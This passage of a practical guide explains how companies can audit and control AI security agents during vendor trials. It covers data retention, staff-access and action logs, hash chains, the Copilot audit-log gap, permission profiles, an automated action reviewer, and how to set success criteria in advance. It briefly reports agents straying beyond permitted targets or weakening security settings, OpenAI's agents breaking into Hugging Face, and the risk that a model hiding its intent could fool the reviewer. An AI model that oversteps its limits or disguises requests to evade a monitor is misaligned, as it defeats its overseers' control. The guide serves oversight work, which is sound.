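Anthropic opened EFS to eligible organisations as a public beta on 23 November, according to Abdullahi. It works on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, Anthropic's own developer platform and the version of that platform sold through AWS. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come in late November. Anthropic's September plan also named Claude Enterprise and Claude Code, but neither is on Pogorelec's list of supported platforms. A company that wants to run its trial through either should ask whether EFS covers it yet.

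OpenAI was testing PSP with early customers in August and planned a wider rollout and a technical white paper for September, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. The white paper now exists, and OpenAI refers customers to one of its appendices in its API documentation. The same documentation describes three arrangements for customers who have, or had, ZDR:

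- **ZDR with PSP.** The customer sets up storage that it controls and meets further technical and operational requirements. OpenAI monitors the text automatically.
- **Private Retention with PSP.** OpenAI keeps the text in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. No person reviews it unless the law requires this.
- **Safety Retention.** OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it.

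OpenAI can move a customer out of ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) for particular models with advance written notice. To move the customer to Safety Retention, OpenAI must consider the change reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A company that chose OpenAI because OpenAI's staff wouldn't read flagged code could therefore lose that protection on the model it was testing.

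The legal exception under Private Retention is also hard to reconcile with the August announcement. If OpenAI's staff have no keys, they couldn't review the text even when the law required it, unless the customer helped or OpenAI had another way to decrypt the logs. A customer should ask which of these applies before sending any code.

For GPT‑6 Cyber, which projects with ZDR can use only with PSP, the company needs its own storage in place before the trial starts.

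Even then, OpenAI keeps copies of data sent through some features, because ZDR doesn't cover the Files API, Agents or Batch. If a tester uploads the company's code through the Files API, OpenAI keeps it until someone deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the tester has set. A team that wants full protection has to send its code in ordinary requests and block those features before testing starts.

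Individual researchers can't use PSP on a consumer plan. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that PSP is for eligible enterprise and API customers, and that ZDR never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. A bug bounty hunter with Daybreak Blue on a Plus plan gets the less restricted model without PSP or ZDR.

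## What the audit logs record and what they can prove

A company that lets a vendor store its prompts can't watch the vendor's staff, so it needs a log to find out whether anyone has opened them. It also has to supervise its own testers and the AI agents they run. Each of these jobs needs a different kind of log:

- A **staff-access log** records when the vendor's employees read a customer's data.
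- An **activity log** records what the customer's own users and administrators do, such as signing in, uploading a file or changing a setting.
- An **action log** records what an AI agent does, including its commands, file changes, network connections and the approvals it receives.

These logs are easy to confuse, partly because Anthropic delivers staff-access and activity entries through the same channel, the Activity Feed of its Compliance API, which customers use to download records into their own systems. But the logs record different things, so a company with only an activity log might know when a tester signed in and have no record that the tester's agent deleted a folder an hour later.

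The table shows the rules as of early December 2026. They come from Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* and its help page on audit logs, and from OpenAI's *Governance*, a guide to administering Codex.

| Record | Kind of log | Who keeps it | For how long | Prompts and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Access Transparency entries | Staff access | Anthropic | 6 years | No |
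| Anthropic's Activity Feed | Activity | Anthropic | 6 years | No |
| Claude Enterprise audit log | Activity | Anthropic | Exports cover the past 180 days | No |
| Claude Code session transcripts | Action | Anthropic | 6 years by default | Yes |
| OpenAI's Compliance API records for Codex | Activity | OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Yes |
| Events exported from Claude Code or Codex | Action | The customer | The customer decides | Prompt text is off by default |

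### When a vendor's employee opens a prompt

Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a staff-access log for eligible customers who ask for it. Say the accounting company's tester sends the login code to Claude through the API, an automated check flags it, and a reviewer opens it on Tuesday 1 December. By Thursday, the company should find an entry in its feed with:

- the time the reviewer opened the message, and the time Anthropic recorded this
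- the reviewer's department, such as Safeguards
- a reason code, which for viewing is either a safety review or an incident affecting the customer
- the ID of the message

The log entry contains neither the prompt nor the reviewer's name. The company can identify the prompt the reviewer read only by looking up the message ID in its own records, so it must have saved the IDs beforehand. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, Claude Code includes these IDs in its raw response records, which a customer has to switch on.

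Anthropic adds a separate log entry when it preserves content beyond the normal period. In the June version of *Access Transparency*, Anthropic preserved content this way only after a person had reviewed it. Automated systems can now preserve content too, so a customer may see that Anthropic has preserved a message without any sign that someone read it. If the customer encrypts its data with its own key, Anthropic re-encrypts the preserved copy without that key, so withdrawing the key doesn't make the copy unreadable.

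The log covers Claude's API, Claude Code used with an API key, and the version of Anthropic's platform sold through AWS. It leaves out Claude Enterprise accounts, the Files API and Microsoft Foundry. The gap matters most on Foundry, where Anthropic's reviewers can read flagged prompts but customers can't get a log of that access. Amazon and Google have their own arrangements. Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* says that Google's entries can include the employee's location and a support case number, which is more than Anthropic reveals about its reviewers.

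An empty log means no person at Anthropic has viewed the covered content. Anthropic's software may still have examined all of it, because Anthropic doesn't log automated processing. The log is reliable only from the day Anthropic enables it, so a company should request it well before a trial.

OpenAI's guide describes records of what customers do, but it doesn't describe a log of OpenAI staff reading prompts. A customer that wants one should ask before signing.

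### What the customer's own users did

An entry in Anthropic's activity log gives the time, the type of activity and the person or program responsible. If a tester starts a chat, for example, the entry includes the tester's email address, a permanent user ID, the network address and the browser. According to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, entries normally appear within a minute. Recording starts when the customer first turns on the Compliance API, and Anthropic doesn't fill in earlier activity.

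Some entries can mislead an investigator:

- An entry may name a user as responsible for something that Anthropic's own software did on the user's behalf.
- A "viewed" entry means that an app loaded a chat or file, possibly in the background. Nobody need have looked at it.
- When the company's retention policy deletes a chat, the feed contains no deletion entry.

Anthropic can also change what old entries contain. Since 24 September 2026, entries about files have no file names, including entries made before then. A company that downloaded its records in August still has the names, but one that relied on Anthropic's copy may have only an ID, which it can't use to find the name if someone has since deleted the file.

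A company can't easily tell whether a download is complete, because Anthropic supplies no total count or checksum. Anthropic advises customers to note where each download started and ended and how many records it contained, and to store a hash of each record, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the record does. With hashes from August, the company could have detected that the September entries differed, although it would still have had to work out that the cause was a new policy and not an intruder.

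Prompts and outputs need a separate download. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta that gives Claude Enterprise customers transcripts of Claude Code sessions. The transcripts include prompts, responses and the agent's tool use, but not the model's private reasoning. The beta does not cover sessions that have zero data retention (ZDR) or use an API key.

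If the accounting company's testers use Claude Code with an API key, the company can get the staff-access log but no transcripts from Anthropic. If they sign in with Enterprise accounts, it can get transcripts but apparently no staff-access log. A company that needs both can use the API and keep its own transcripts.

OpenAI's records for Codex include the text of prompts and responses, along with the user, time and model. OpenAI keeps them for at most 30 days, so a company that waited until the end of a six-week trial to download them would lose about the first two weeks. The records also exclude anyone who uses Codex with an API key, so teams that work this way need another source.

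### What the agent did

Claude Code and Codex can export records of their actions through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending monitoring data. The customer chooses where to send the records and how long to keep them.

When the accounting company's tester asks Claude Code to test the password reset, the agent might write and run a script. Claude Code would export an event for the prompt, one for the decision to let the script run, and one for the result. All three carry the same prompt ID, so an investigator can trace the script to the request that led to it.

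By default, these events contain little detail. The company could see that the agent had run a command that took three seconds and succeeded, but not what the command was. An administrator can turn on logging of commands, file names and other details, but Claude Code cuts off each value in a tool's recorded input at 512 characters. If the agent writes a long exploit to a file, the event may contain only the beginning. The details can also include passwords or source code, so the log may need as much protection as the code.

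The decision event shows whether someone approved the action or a setting allowed it. If the tester approves a type of file edit for the rest of a session, Claude Code attributes the later approvals to "config", the same label it uses for company policy. An investigator can't tell from that label which rule applied or who created it.

The events include the tester's email address if the tester has signed in with a Claude account. If the tester uses an API key or a cloud provider, the events contain only an installation ID and a session ID. The tester's company then has to add the tester's identity itself, for example through settings that its administrators control.

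Records can also be lost before they reach the company. If Claude Code can't contact the company's log server, it keeps working and, by default, drops the records without showing an error, according to Anthropic's developer guide. Claude Code numbers its events, so missing numbers in the middle of a session can reveal a loss. But if the connection fails near the end, the numbers stop just as they would if the agent had finished. A tester might also turn off the log export unless an administrator has locked that setting.

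Codex has a similar set of events. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) lists one that records the approval policy and sandbox mode at the start of each session. A sandbox limits which files and networks a program can reach. Codex can also record whether its network filter allowed or blocked a connection. Claude Code's list of events has no direct equivalent for connections that a command opens, so a company may also need records from its own network.

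In May, OpenAI (2026) explained why it uses both kinds of record. An ordinary security tool can detect that Codex started a suspicious program, but the Codex log can show what the user had asked for. At OpenAI, an AI agent reads the request, approvals and results, then assesses for the security team whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or something worse.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

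Anyone who can edit a log can hide what happened. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable, usually with hashes. In the simplest version, a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on the entry and on the previous code:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its code and H is the hash function.

The table shows a chain of four entries. To keep the arithmetic easy, each entry is the number of a message that a reviewer opened. Each entry's code is the last two digits of 7 times the previous code plus the message number, with 0 as the previous code for the first entry.

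| Entry | Message opened | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 52 | 7 × 12 + 52 = 136 | 36 |
| 3 | 30 | 7 × 36 + 30 = 282 | 82 |
| 4 | 85 | 7 × 82 + 85 = 659 | 59 |

If someone changes entry 2 from 52 to 53, its code should become 37, but the log still has 36, so a check fails. Correcting that code makes the code for entry 3 wrong. Recalculating all the later codes makes the chain consistent again, but it now ends in 08 instead of 59. Someone who kept a copy of the old final code can see that the log has changed, but without that copy the new chain looks genuine.

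If someone deletes entry 4, the last in the log, the remaining entries and codes still match. The customer can detect the deletion only if someone had already stored a copy of entry 4's code, 59, elsewhere. If the last code stored elsewhere was 82, it proves nothing about entry 4.

The chain can't reveal an access that was never logged. For example, a reviewer might open message 60 between entries 2 and 3 with a tool that doesn't write to the log. The chain is unchanged, so every check succeeds. Storing the codes elsewhere doesn't help, because no code ever depended on the missing entry.

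A forger could find a different entry with the same two-digit code in seconds. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes instead of 100 and is designed to make this infeasible.

### Anthropic's "tamper-proof" reviewer log

For Covered Models, Anthropic says it records every instance of reviewer access in "a tamper-proof log that reviewers cannot suppress or modify". A hash chain can support the promise that reviewers can't modify entries, but not that every access creates an entry.

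Since June, Anthropic has offered a transparency log, in beta, that lets customers with Access Transparency check part of this themselves. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, defines such a log as an append-only, globally consistent list with efficient proofs. An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a given entry, and a consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in the older one.

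Logs of this kind usually combine hashes in pairs and repeat this with the results until a single hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, makes checking an entry much faster than in a chain. In a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, a customer can check one entry with 20 other hashes, one for each round of pairing.

The accounting company would regularly save the log's latest signed code on its own systems. If Anthropic later removed an entry made before then, it couldn't produce a valid consistency proof. But Anthropic could, in principle, show the company one version of the log and an auditor another. OSS NA's *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026) explains that outside witnesses can prevent this by comparing the signed codes. A company without a witness could compare its saved code with its auditor's.

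The promise that reviewers can't suppress entries depends on Anthropic's internal tools. Anthropic says it has built logging into the tools that can reach covered content. If an engineer found another way to copy the data, the transparency log would contain no entry and all its proofs would still work. An independent audit of the tools and the data permissions would provide better evidence of whether all access is logged than any check by the customer.

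"Tamper-evident" would be a more accurate description than "tamper-proof", because hashes can help a customer prove that a company deleted a log on its own servers but don't prevent the deletion. Customers without Access Transparency can't check whether a log was deleted, and the transparency log doesn't cover events from before its creation.

Customers also need to read the entries. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes checking that an operator runs a log correctly from looking for evidence of wrongdoing in it. All the proofs could succeed on a log that shows Anthropic's staff opened 400 of the accounting company's messages in one night, and the company should still ask why.

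One way to test the log is to ask Anthropic to open an agreed, harmless message during the trial. If no entry appears within two business days, the log is incomplete. An entry would show that logging works for the tool used to open the message, but not that every other way of reaching the data is logged.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot fault

The audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read and summarise a company's files, had this kind of gap in 2025. Copilot normally creates an audit entry when it opens a file for a user. On 4 July, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that some entries were missing while he was trying to trigger them to test a product that used them.

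Korman found that he could cause the fault on purpose by asking Copilot to summarise a file without giving him a link to it. He got the summary, and the audit log stayed empty. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, this worked on any file. An employee about to join a competitor could have used it to read confidential documents without leaving a record. The log should have recorded every file Copilot read, but whether it did seems to have depended on how Copilot presented its answer.

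Korman reported the problem to Microsoft. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although according to its tracking page Microsoft was still trying to reproduce the fault. Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. It deployed the fix automatically, so customers had nothing to install, but the fix couldn't restore the missing entries.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but didn't give it a CVE number. According to Korman, Microsoft first said that it reserved these numbers for fixes that required customers to act, and later that the flaw wasn't rated "critical". Korman says that in a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes this decision as reported rather than confirmed.

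Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem about a year earlier. If so, customers' logs may have been unreliable for more than a year.

An affected customer would have had trouble working out what it had missed. Microsoft's audit log contains only metadata about Copilot, not the text of prompts, according to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*. The customer could use a separate Microsoft tool to search any prompts it had kept and look for requests to leave out a link. That might find deliberate cases, but the fault could also happen by chance, as it did when Korman first saw it.

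A company starting a security preview can look for similar gaps the way Korman did. It can have the tool open a known file, run a known command and contact a known server, then check that each action appears in the log. It should phrase the requests in several ways and repeat the test after product updates, which could break the logging.

### Linking an agent's actions to its permission

A perfect record of an agent's commands doesn't show whether the agent had permission to run them. If the accounting company's test order is only "test the login service", someone has to decide whether each command falls within it. That decision is easier if the company turns the order into limits that software can enforce and record.

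In August, a month after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI advised Daybreak customers to run security work in a sandbox without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet, and to test the sandbox's boundaries regularly. It also told them to specify which systems and actions are authorised and to enforce those limits with permission profiles.

A permission profile for Codex lists the folders an agent may change, the files it may not open and the internet addresses it may contact. For the login test, the company could let the agent edit a copy of the login service and connect only to a single test server, and block it from opening files that contain passwords. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, administrators can restrict which profiles employees may use, and Codex then denies all others.

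The lists of allowed addresses need to be narrow. One of OpenAI's sample profiles allows every address under github.com, which is convenient for ordinary programming but in a security test would let the agent contact a service that hosts many other people's code.

**What happens at the boundary.** Codex carries out actions inside the sandbox without asking. If the agent wants to go beyond it, for example to contact a second server, it must request approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a separate AI agent can decide on such requests instead of a person:

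1. The reviewer receives the exact request and a short transcript of the session, without the main agent's hidden reasoning.
2. It compares the action with a written policy and what the user asked for, then gives a decision and a reason.
3. If it approves, the action goes ahead. If it refuses, Codex instructs the main agent to find a safer method or ask the user, and not to work around the refusal.
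4. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn.

A user can override a refusal for one exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

Automatic review saves people a lot of work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

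The high approval rate shows that the reviewer rarely interrupts ordinary work, but not that the approved actions were safe. OpenAI tested safety with invented dangerous cases. The reviewer refused 99.3% of actions prompted by malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages, but only 90.3% of those in which the agent went too far on its own, such as by weakening security settings.

In OpenAI's example, more than nine in ten actions never reached the reviewer. If the accounting company mistakenly put its real customer database in the sandbox, the agent could delete records without a review. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers misled the reviewer, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

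The standard policy also causes a problem for security teams because it aims to block attempts to find passwords and login tokens, which a penetration tester may have permission to do. OpenAI lets companies change the policy and advises them to start from the full default text. A company should add an exception that covers only the systems in its test order.

**Recording which limits applied.** The log should show the limits in force when the agent acted, because someone may change them later. Claude Code can label every event with text the company chooses, such as a test order number. It can also record a hash of the settings that administrators have imposed. If the company keeps the approved settings with the test order, it can hash them and compare the result with the logged hash to confirm that the tester's machine used them. Anthropic leaves this hash off by default because someone could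 work out a short list of settings by hashing guesses until one matched.

### A minimum log entry

No single vendor log contains everything a company needs to judge an action afterwards. The table combines the necessary fields into one entry for the accounting company's login test.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 214, on 1 December 2026 at 14:05:09 UTC | When did this happen, and is an earlier entry missing? |
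| Person and session | The tester's staff ID, session 88 | Who started the agent? |
| Authorisation | Test order 31, valid until 11 December | Who permitted the test, on which systems and until when? |
| Model and access tier | Claude Mythos 5.2, Red Team Access | Which vendor safeguards applied? |
| Settings hash | Hash of the approved settings | What limits did the company impose? |
| Action | The full command | What did the agent try to do? |
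| Target | The login test server and its address | Did the authorisation cover this system? |
| Decision | Approved by a named colleague, with a reason | Who or what allowed the action, and why? |
| Result | Succeeded after three seconds, one test account changed | Did the action happen, and what did it change? |
| Message ID | The vendor's ID for the model's response | Which exchange led to this, and did the vendor's staff read it? |
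| Content hash | Hash of the prompt and output | Has anyone altered the stored transcript? |
| Chain code | Hash of this entry and the previous code | Has anyone altered the log? |

The log entry leaves out the prompt and output, so the company can delete those after a few weeks and keep the log for years. The log still needs protection because a command or target recorded in it can reveal an unfixed flaw.

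Someone outside the testing team should control the log and store a copy of the latest chain code elsewhere, for example with the company's auditor. If they do this at 18:00 every day, a person who cuts off the end of the log can hide at most one day's entries.

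## Setting success criteria before the trial starts

To decide whether a tool was worth having, a company needs success criteria, meaning measures and pass marks that it writes down before the trial begins. Without them, even a log of every action in the trial may not be enough to decide.

The vendors leave participants to set their own success criteria. Anthropic's sign-up terms for Claude Code Security and OpenAI's listed factors for Daybreak access concern the applicant and include no pass mark for the tool. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June 2026, it required new members to meet its security requirements but announced no performance target.

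When Glasswing launched on 7 April, Anthropic made one commitment, which was to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on the fixes and improvements it could disclose. It published a first update in May, well before the deadline. But the commitment set no target, so no result could have counted as a failure. The security writer Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, also objected that Anthropic withheld the details behind its figures.

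### Why criteria chosen afterwards mislead

Suppose a company measures a useless tool in ten independent ways, and each measure has a 10% chance of looking good by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the company picks its measure after seeing the results, it can usually find a reason to approve the tool.

Choosing which test cases count has a similar effect. In 2019, Sonar tested its code scanner, SonarQube, on 1,572 cases from a public benchmark. *Takeaways from building a SAST product* reports that Sonar discarded 372 cases it considered irrelevant to security and scored 84 out of 100 on the rest. Many of the discarded cases treated creating a reference to a file as a flaw, even if the program never read or wrote the file. Sonar may well be right about that, but a tool's maker has an interest in which tests count. A company that wants to drop test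 cases should do so before it runs the tool.

The company can later prove that it didn't change the pass marks if, before the trial, it puts the criteria and the answer key in one file and sends a hash of the file to its auditor and the vendor. Anthropic similarly published hashes of undisclosed flaws in April. If the company has to change a criterion, it should do so before anyone has seen results, and record the date and the reason.

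### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Confirmed reports ÷ all reports | How many reports are real |
| Recall | Known or planted flaws found ÷ all known or planted flaws | How much the tool misses |
| Severity accuracy | Confirmed flaws with the right severity rating ÷ all confirmed flaws | Whether the ratings are a safe guide to what to fix first |
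| Staff hours per confirmed flaw | All hours spent checking reports ÷ confirmed flaws | What the findings cost in labour |
| Share fixed | Confirmed flaws with a working fix ÷ all confirmed flaws | Whether the product became safer |
| Harm | Count of outages, damaged data and actions outside the permitted targets | Whether the tool is safe to run |

Precision and recall should be used together, because a tool can reach 100% precision by reporting one obvious flaw and stopping, or 100% recall by flagging every line of code. Before calculating either, the company should merge duplicate reports so that a tool doesn't get credit for five flaws when it describes the same one five times.

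A company can calculate a tool's recall only on flaws it already knows about, including any it planted for the trial, because nobody knows how many flaws a real product contains.

Severity accuracy counts all rating mistakes equally, even though rating a critical flaw as minor may leave it open for months, while the opposite mistake wastes someone's afternoon. The company should therefore set a separate limit on how often the tool rates critical flaws as minor.

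The share of findings fixed depends heavily on which findings are counted. About five months after Glasswing began, VulnCheck counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. Dividing the same 202 by the 2,736 findings in Anthropic's disclosure ledger gives 7.4%. Both figures are correct, so a company that hasn't chosen between them before the trial can later pick whichever suits it.

A small trial without any harm is limited evidence that an agent is safe. If an agent completes 50 runs without leaving its permitted targets, it could still stray in as many as about 6% of runs. At that rate, it would complete 50 clean runs about one time in 20. In OpenAI's test without safety instructions, GPT‑6 Cyber strayed in 0.07% of runs. A company testing an agent with that rate would see no straying in 50 runs about 97% of the time. A trial this small can reveal an agent that strays often, but the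 company still needs a sandbox to contain rare mistakes.

### The OWASP Benchmark score

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security, publishes a ready-made test. Version 1.2 of its Benchmark is a Java web application with 2,740 test cases. Each case contains either a real flaw of one type or harmless code that resembles it. OWASP scores a tool by subtracting one rate from another:

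score = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of real flaws that the tool flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A tool that flags 98% of the real flaws and 5% of the harmless cases scores 93 out of 100, which is the first rate minus the second. A tool that flags everything or nothing scores zero because its two rates are equal, and a tool that flips a coin scores zero on average.

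OWASP calculates the rates for each type of flaw and then averages them. The 35 cases of XPath injection, a rare type, therefore count as much as the 504 cases of SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query.

A high score doesn't guarantee high precision on real code. According to *QASecClaw* (2026), 1,415 of the Benchmark's cases are vulnerable and 1,325 are safe. With the rates above, the tool would flag about 1,387 real flaws and 66 harmless cases, for a precision of 95%. If the accounting company's product had 10,000 places where a flaw could occur but only 20 actual flaws, the same rates would mean finding nearly all 20 and raising 499 false alarms. The tool's precision would then be below 4%, even though its OWASP score would still be 93.

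The Benchmark is also fairly easy. OWASP itself says that most of its cases are considerably simpler than real applications, and Datadog, a monitoring company, has reported a perfect score for its own product. (OWASP warns that a commercial tool's licence may forbid publishing its score.)

OWASP publishes the correct answers to its Benchmark in a spreadsheet. *OpenAnt* (2026) argues that the Benchmark is probably in the training data of modern models, so a high score may come from memorised answers rather than skill.

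To measure how much prior exposure to a test can inflate scores, *RustMizan* (2026) trained three models on a set of flaws and then tested them on the same set. All three detected more flaws than before. After changes to the code that the paper calls benign, the inflation in the score for pointing to the right lines fell by up to 71.2 points out of 100. But some of the models still did well at deciding whether the altered code was vulnerable, so altering an old test is weaker protection than writing a new one.

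Models don't always memorise benchmark answers. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) gave three models only the number of each OWASP case and asked whether the case was vulnerable. They were right 49.8% to 51.6% of the time, no better than answering "vulnerable" every time, which would score 51.6%. The models therefore probably hadn't memorised the answers by number, though they might still have recognised the code. A more convincing test used five open-source projects with flaws dated 10 to 12 months after the model's known training cutoff. On these projects, an agent that separates a scanner's real findings from its false alarms achieved an F1 score of 95.5%. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high.

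### Planting flaws the model hasn't seen

The accounting company's safest option is to write new flaws into a private copy of its own product. A developer who won't take part in the rest of the trial could base the flaws on the company's past mistakes, such as letting one customer open another's invoices. The developer should also add some harmless code that looks dangerous, to see whether the tool raises false alarms.

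The tool must not be able to look up the answers. An AI agent that can read the project's version history could find them in the developer's latest changes. The company should remove the history from the test copy, store the answer key elsewhere and block access to the original code. It should also make sure nobody can accidentally release the test copy to customers.

Planted flaws may be much easier or harder to find than the flaws already in the product, because they reflect one developer's idea of a realistic mistake. Adding real flaws that the company found and fixed privately makes the test more representative. For a later trial, the company should plant new flaws, since the vendor may have stored the old code.

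### Baselines and blind triage

A result means little until the company compares it with what it could achieve without the new tool. For a restricted preview, a public model with its ordinary safeguards is a good baseline. Suppose the restricted tool finds 28 planted flaws and the public model finds 24 of them. The company would be accepting the programme's conditions, including any data retention, to find four more flaws. The comparison is fair only if both tools get the same code, time and budget.

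Triage means checking each report and deciding whether it is real. Reviewers may accept a report too quickly if they know it comes from an impressive new model, or reject it too quickly if they fear for their jobs. In blind triage, they don't know which tool wrote the report. Someone else removes the tools' names, puts the reports into the same format and mixes them together. Two reviewers then separately judge each report and rate its severity before they see the tool's rating. A third settles disagreements.

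Language models have a recognisable style, so the blinding may fail. The company can check this at the end by asking reviewers to guess which tool wrote each report. If they do much better than chance, the company should treat the precision figures with more caution.

### A worked trial

Suppose the company runs its preview tool on two copies of its code. On the copy with 40 planted flaws, the tool finds 28. On the ordinary copy, it makes 120 separate reports, and reviewers confirm 90 of them after 180 hours of triage.

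The tool's recall is 70% and its precision is 75%, but both could partly reflect luck. A different set of 40 flaws might have given 24 or 32. A 95% confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of trials. One good method for percentages is the Wilson interval. Its ends are the two values of p that satisfy

|observed rate − p| = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

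where n is the number of planted flaws or reports. For recall, n is 40 and the ends are about 55% and 82%.

Before the trial, the company decided that the lower end of each interval had to reach 60%.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 28 of 40 (70%) | 55% to 82% | Fails |
| Precision | 90 of 120 (75%) | 67% to 82% | Passes |

Both averages are well above 60%, but the tool fails on recall because the company tested too few flaws to rule out a true recall below 60%.

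With 40 planted flaws, the tool had to find 31 to pass. A fairly good tool, one that finds 70% of such flaws on average, would do that only about one time in five. With 100 planted flaws, finding 70 would have been enough, and with roughly 180, such a tool would have an 80% chance of passing. The company should do this calculation before the trial, while it can still plant more flaws or lower the pass mark.

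Triage took 2 hours per confirmed flaw, including the time reviewers spent on the 30 reports they didn't confirm. Dividing by all 120 reports would lower the figure to 1.5 hours and understate the work required for each confirmed flaw.

The precision result also depends on whether planted flaws count, which the criteria should state. If the company had used only one copy, with the planted flaws in it, 28 of the 90 confirmed reports would describe flaws it had planted itself. Excluding those 28 would leave 62 real discoveries in 92 reports, or 67%. The lower end of the interval around that figure is about 57%, so the tool would also fail the precision criterion.

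The Wilson interval assumes that the results are independent. If 20 of the reports describe the same careless habit in 20 places, they are closer to one result than to 20, and the interval is too narrow.

### When to stop early

Stopping a trial as soon as the results look good makes a weak tool more likely to pass. Suppose a tool's reports are right half the time, and a company wants at least 75% of them confirmed. If the company checks once, after eight reports, the tool has a 14% chance of passing by luck. If the company also checks after four reports and stops if at least three are confirmed, the chance rises to 34%.

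The company can safely stop the trial once the tool can no longer pass. In the worked trial, this happens at the tenth missed flaw, because the tool can then find at most 30 of the 40 flaws and needs 31 to pass. Stopping then saves money without making the tool more likely to pass by luck.

If the tool damages data or contacts a system outside its permitted targets, someone should stop the trial at once, however good the results are. The criteria should name who can stop the trial, who may restart it, and on what conditions. The company should also set a budget and an end date, and decide what to do with findings that arrive after that date.

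### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested AI security tools under published rules from 2023 to 2025. DARPA (2023) asked the public to comment on its scoring system in December 2023. The *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) then listed each revision with its date. For the final, DARPA (2025) announced the scoring guide in March 2025, three months before the scored round opened on 26 June. It also held three unscored rounds beforehand so that teams could fix problems. A company can likewise hold a short unscored practice run.

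*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven teams entered systems that ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software written in C and Java, and wrote most of them by hand so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. Some of the software contained no planted flaws.

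Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a team could earn up to 2 points for an input that proved a flaw by crashing the program, up to 6 for a patch, and 1 for correctly judging someone else's bug report. These values fell steadily to half by each task's deadline. Pairing a proof with the right patch added half of their combined value, and a wrong pairing reduced the team's score.

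DARPA then multiplied the total for each task by an accuracy factor, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Suppose a team proves a flaw at the start of a 12-hour task, for 2 points, and patches it after six hours, for 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. Pairing the two correctly adds 3.25 points, for a total of 9.75. If the team also submitted three patches that fixed nothing, half of its six submissions were accurate. The accuracy factor is then 0.9375, which reduces the score to 9.14 points.

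This is a mild penalty for being wrong half the time. It suited a research contest meant to encourage teams to experiment. A company that pays people to check every report would want a harsher penalty.

DARPA expected teams to look for loopholes. A patch had to build, pass the program's functional tests and prevent crashes from every input that any team or organiser had found to trigger that flaw. Teams weren't allowed to fix a memory error by deleting every instruction that frees memory, or to find planted flaws by comparing the code with the public original. Submissions made after a team used up its budget didn't count.

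A company should agree on its list of planted flaws before the tool runs. DARPA defined its flaws partly after the round, by working out which crashes had the same cause. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of 70 planted flaws, of which the teams had found 54, or 77%. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raised the share found to 86%.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, which is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted (Zhang and colleagues count 25). These are combined results for seven systems, so a company that buys one of them should expect less.

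Zhang and colleagues added the baseline that the contest lacked by running an ordinary fuzzer, an older kind of tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws (30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java). The teams found 22 flaws that it missed, mostly thanks to language models. The fuzzer had an easier job, because the researchers pointed it only at parts of the software that led to a flaw and gave it three attempts. Even so, without this comparison a reader might credit AI for finding flaws that a much older method could also find.

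Reliability also affected the ranking. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, and gained most of its lead after close rivals' systems stopped working. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it crashed. A company should therefore decide before the trial how to treat an unfinished scan. Counting every flaw in it as missed is strict but realistic.

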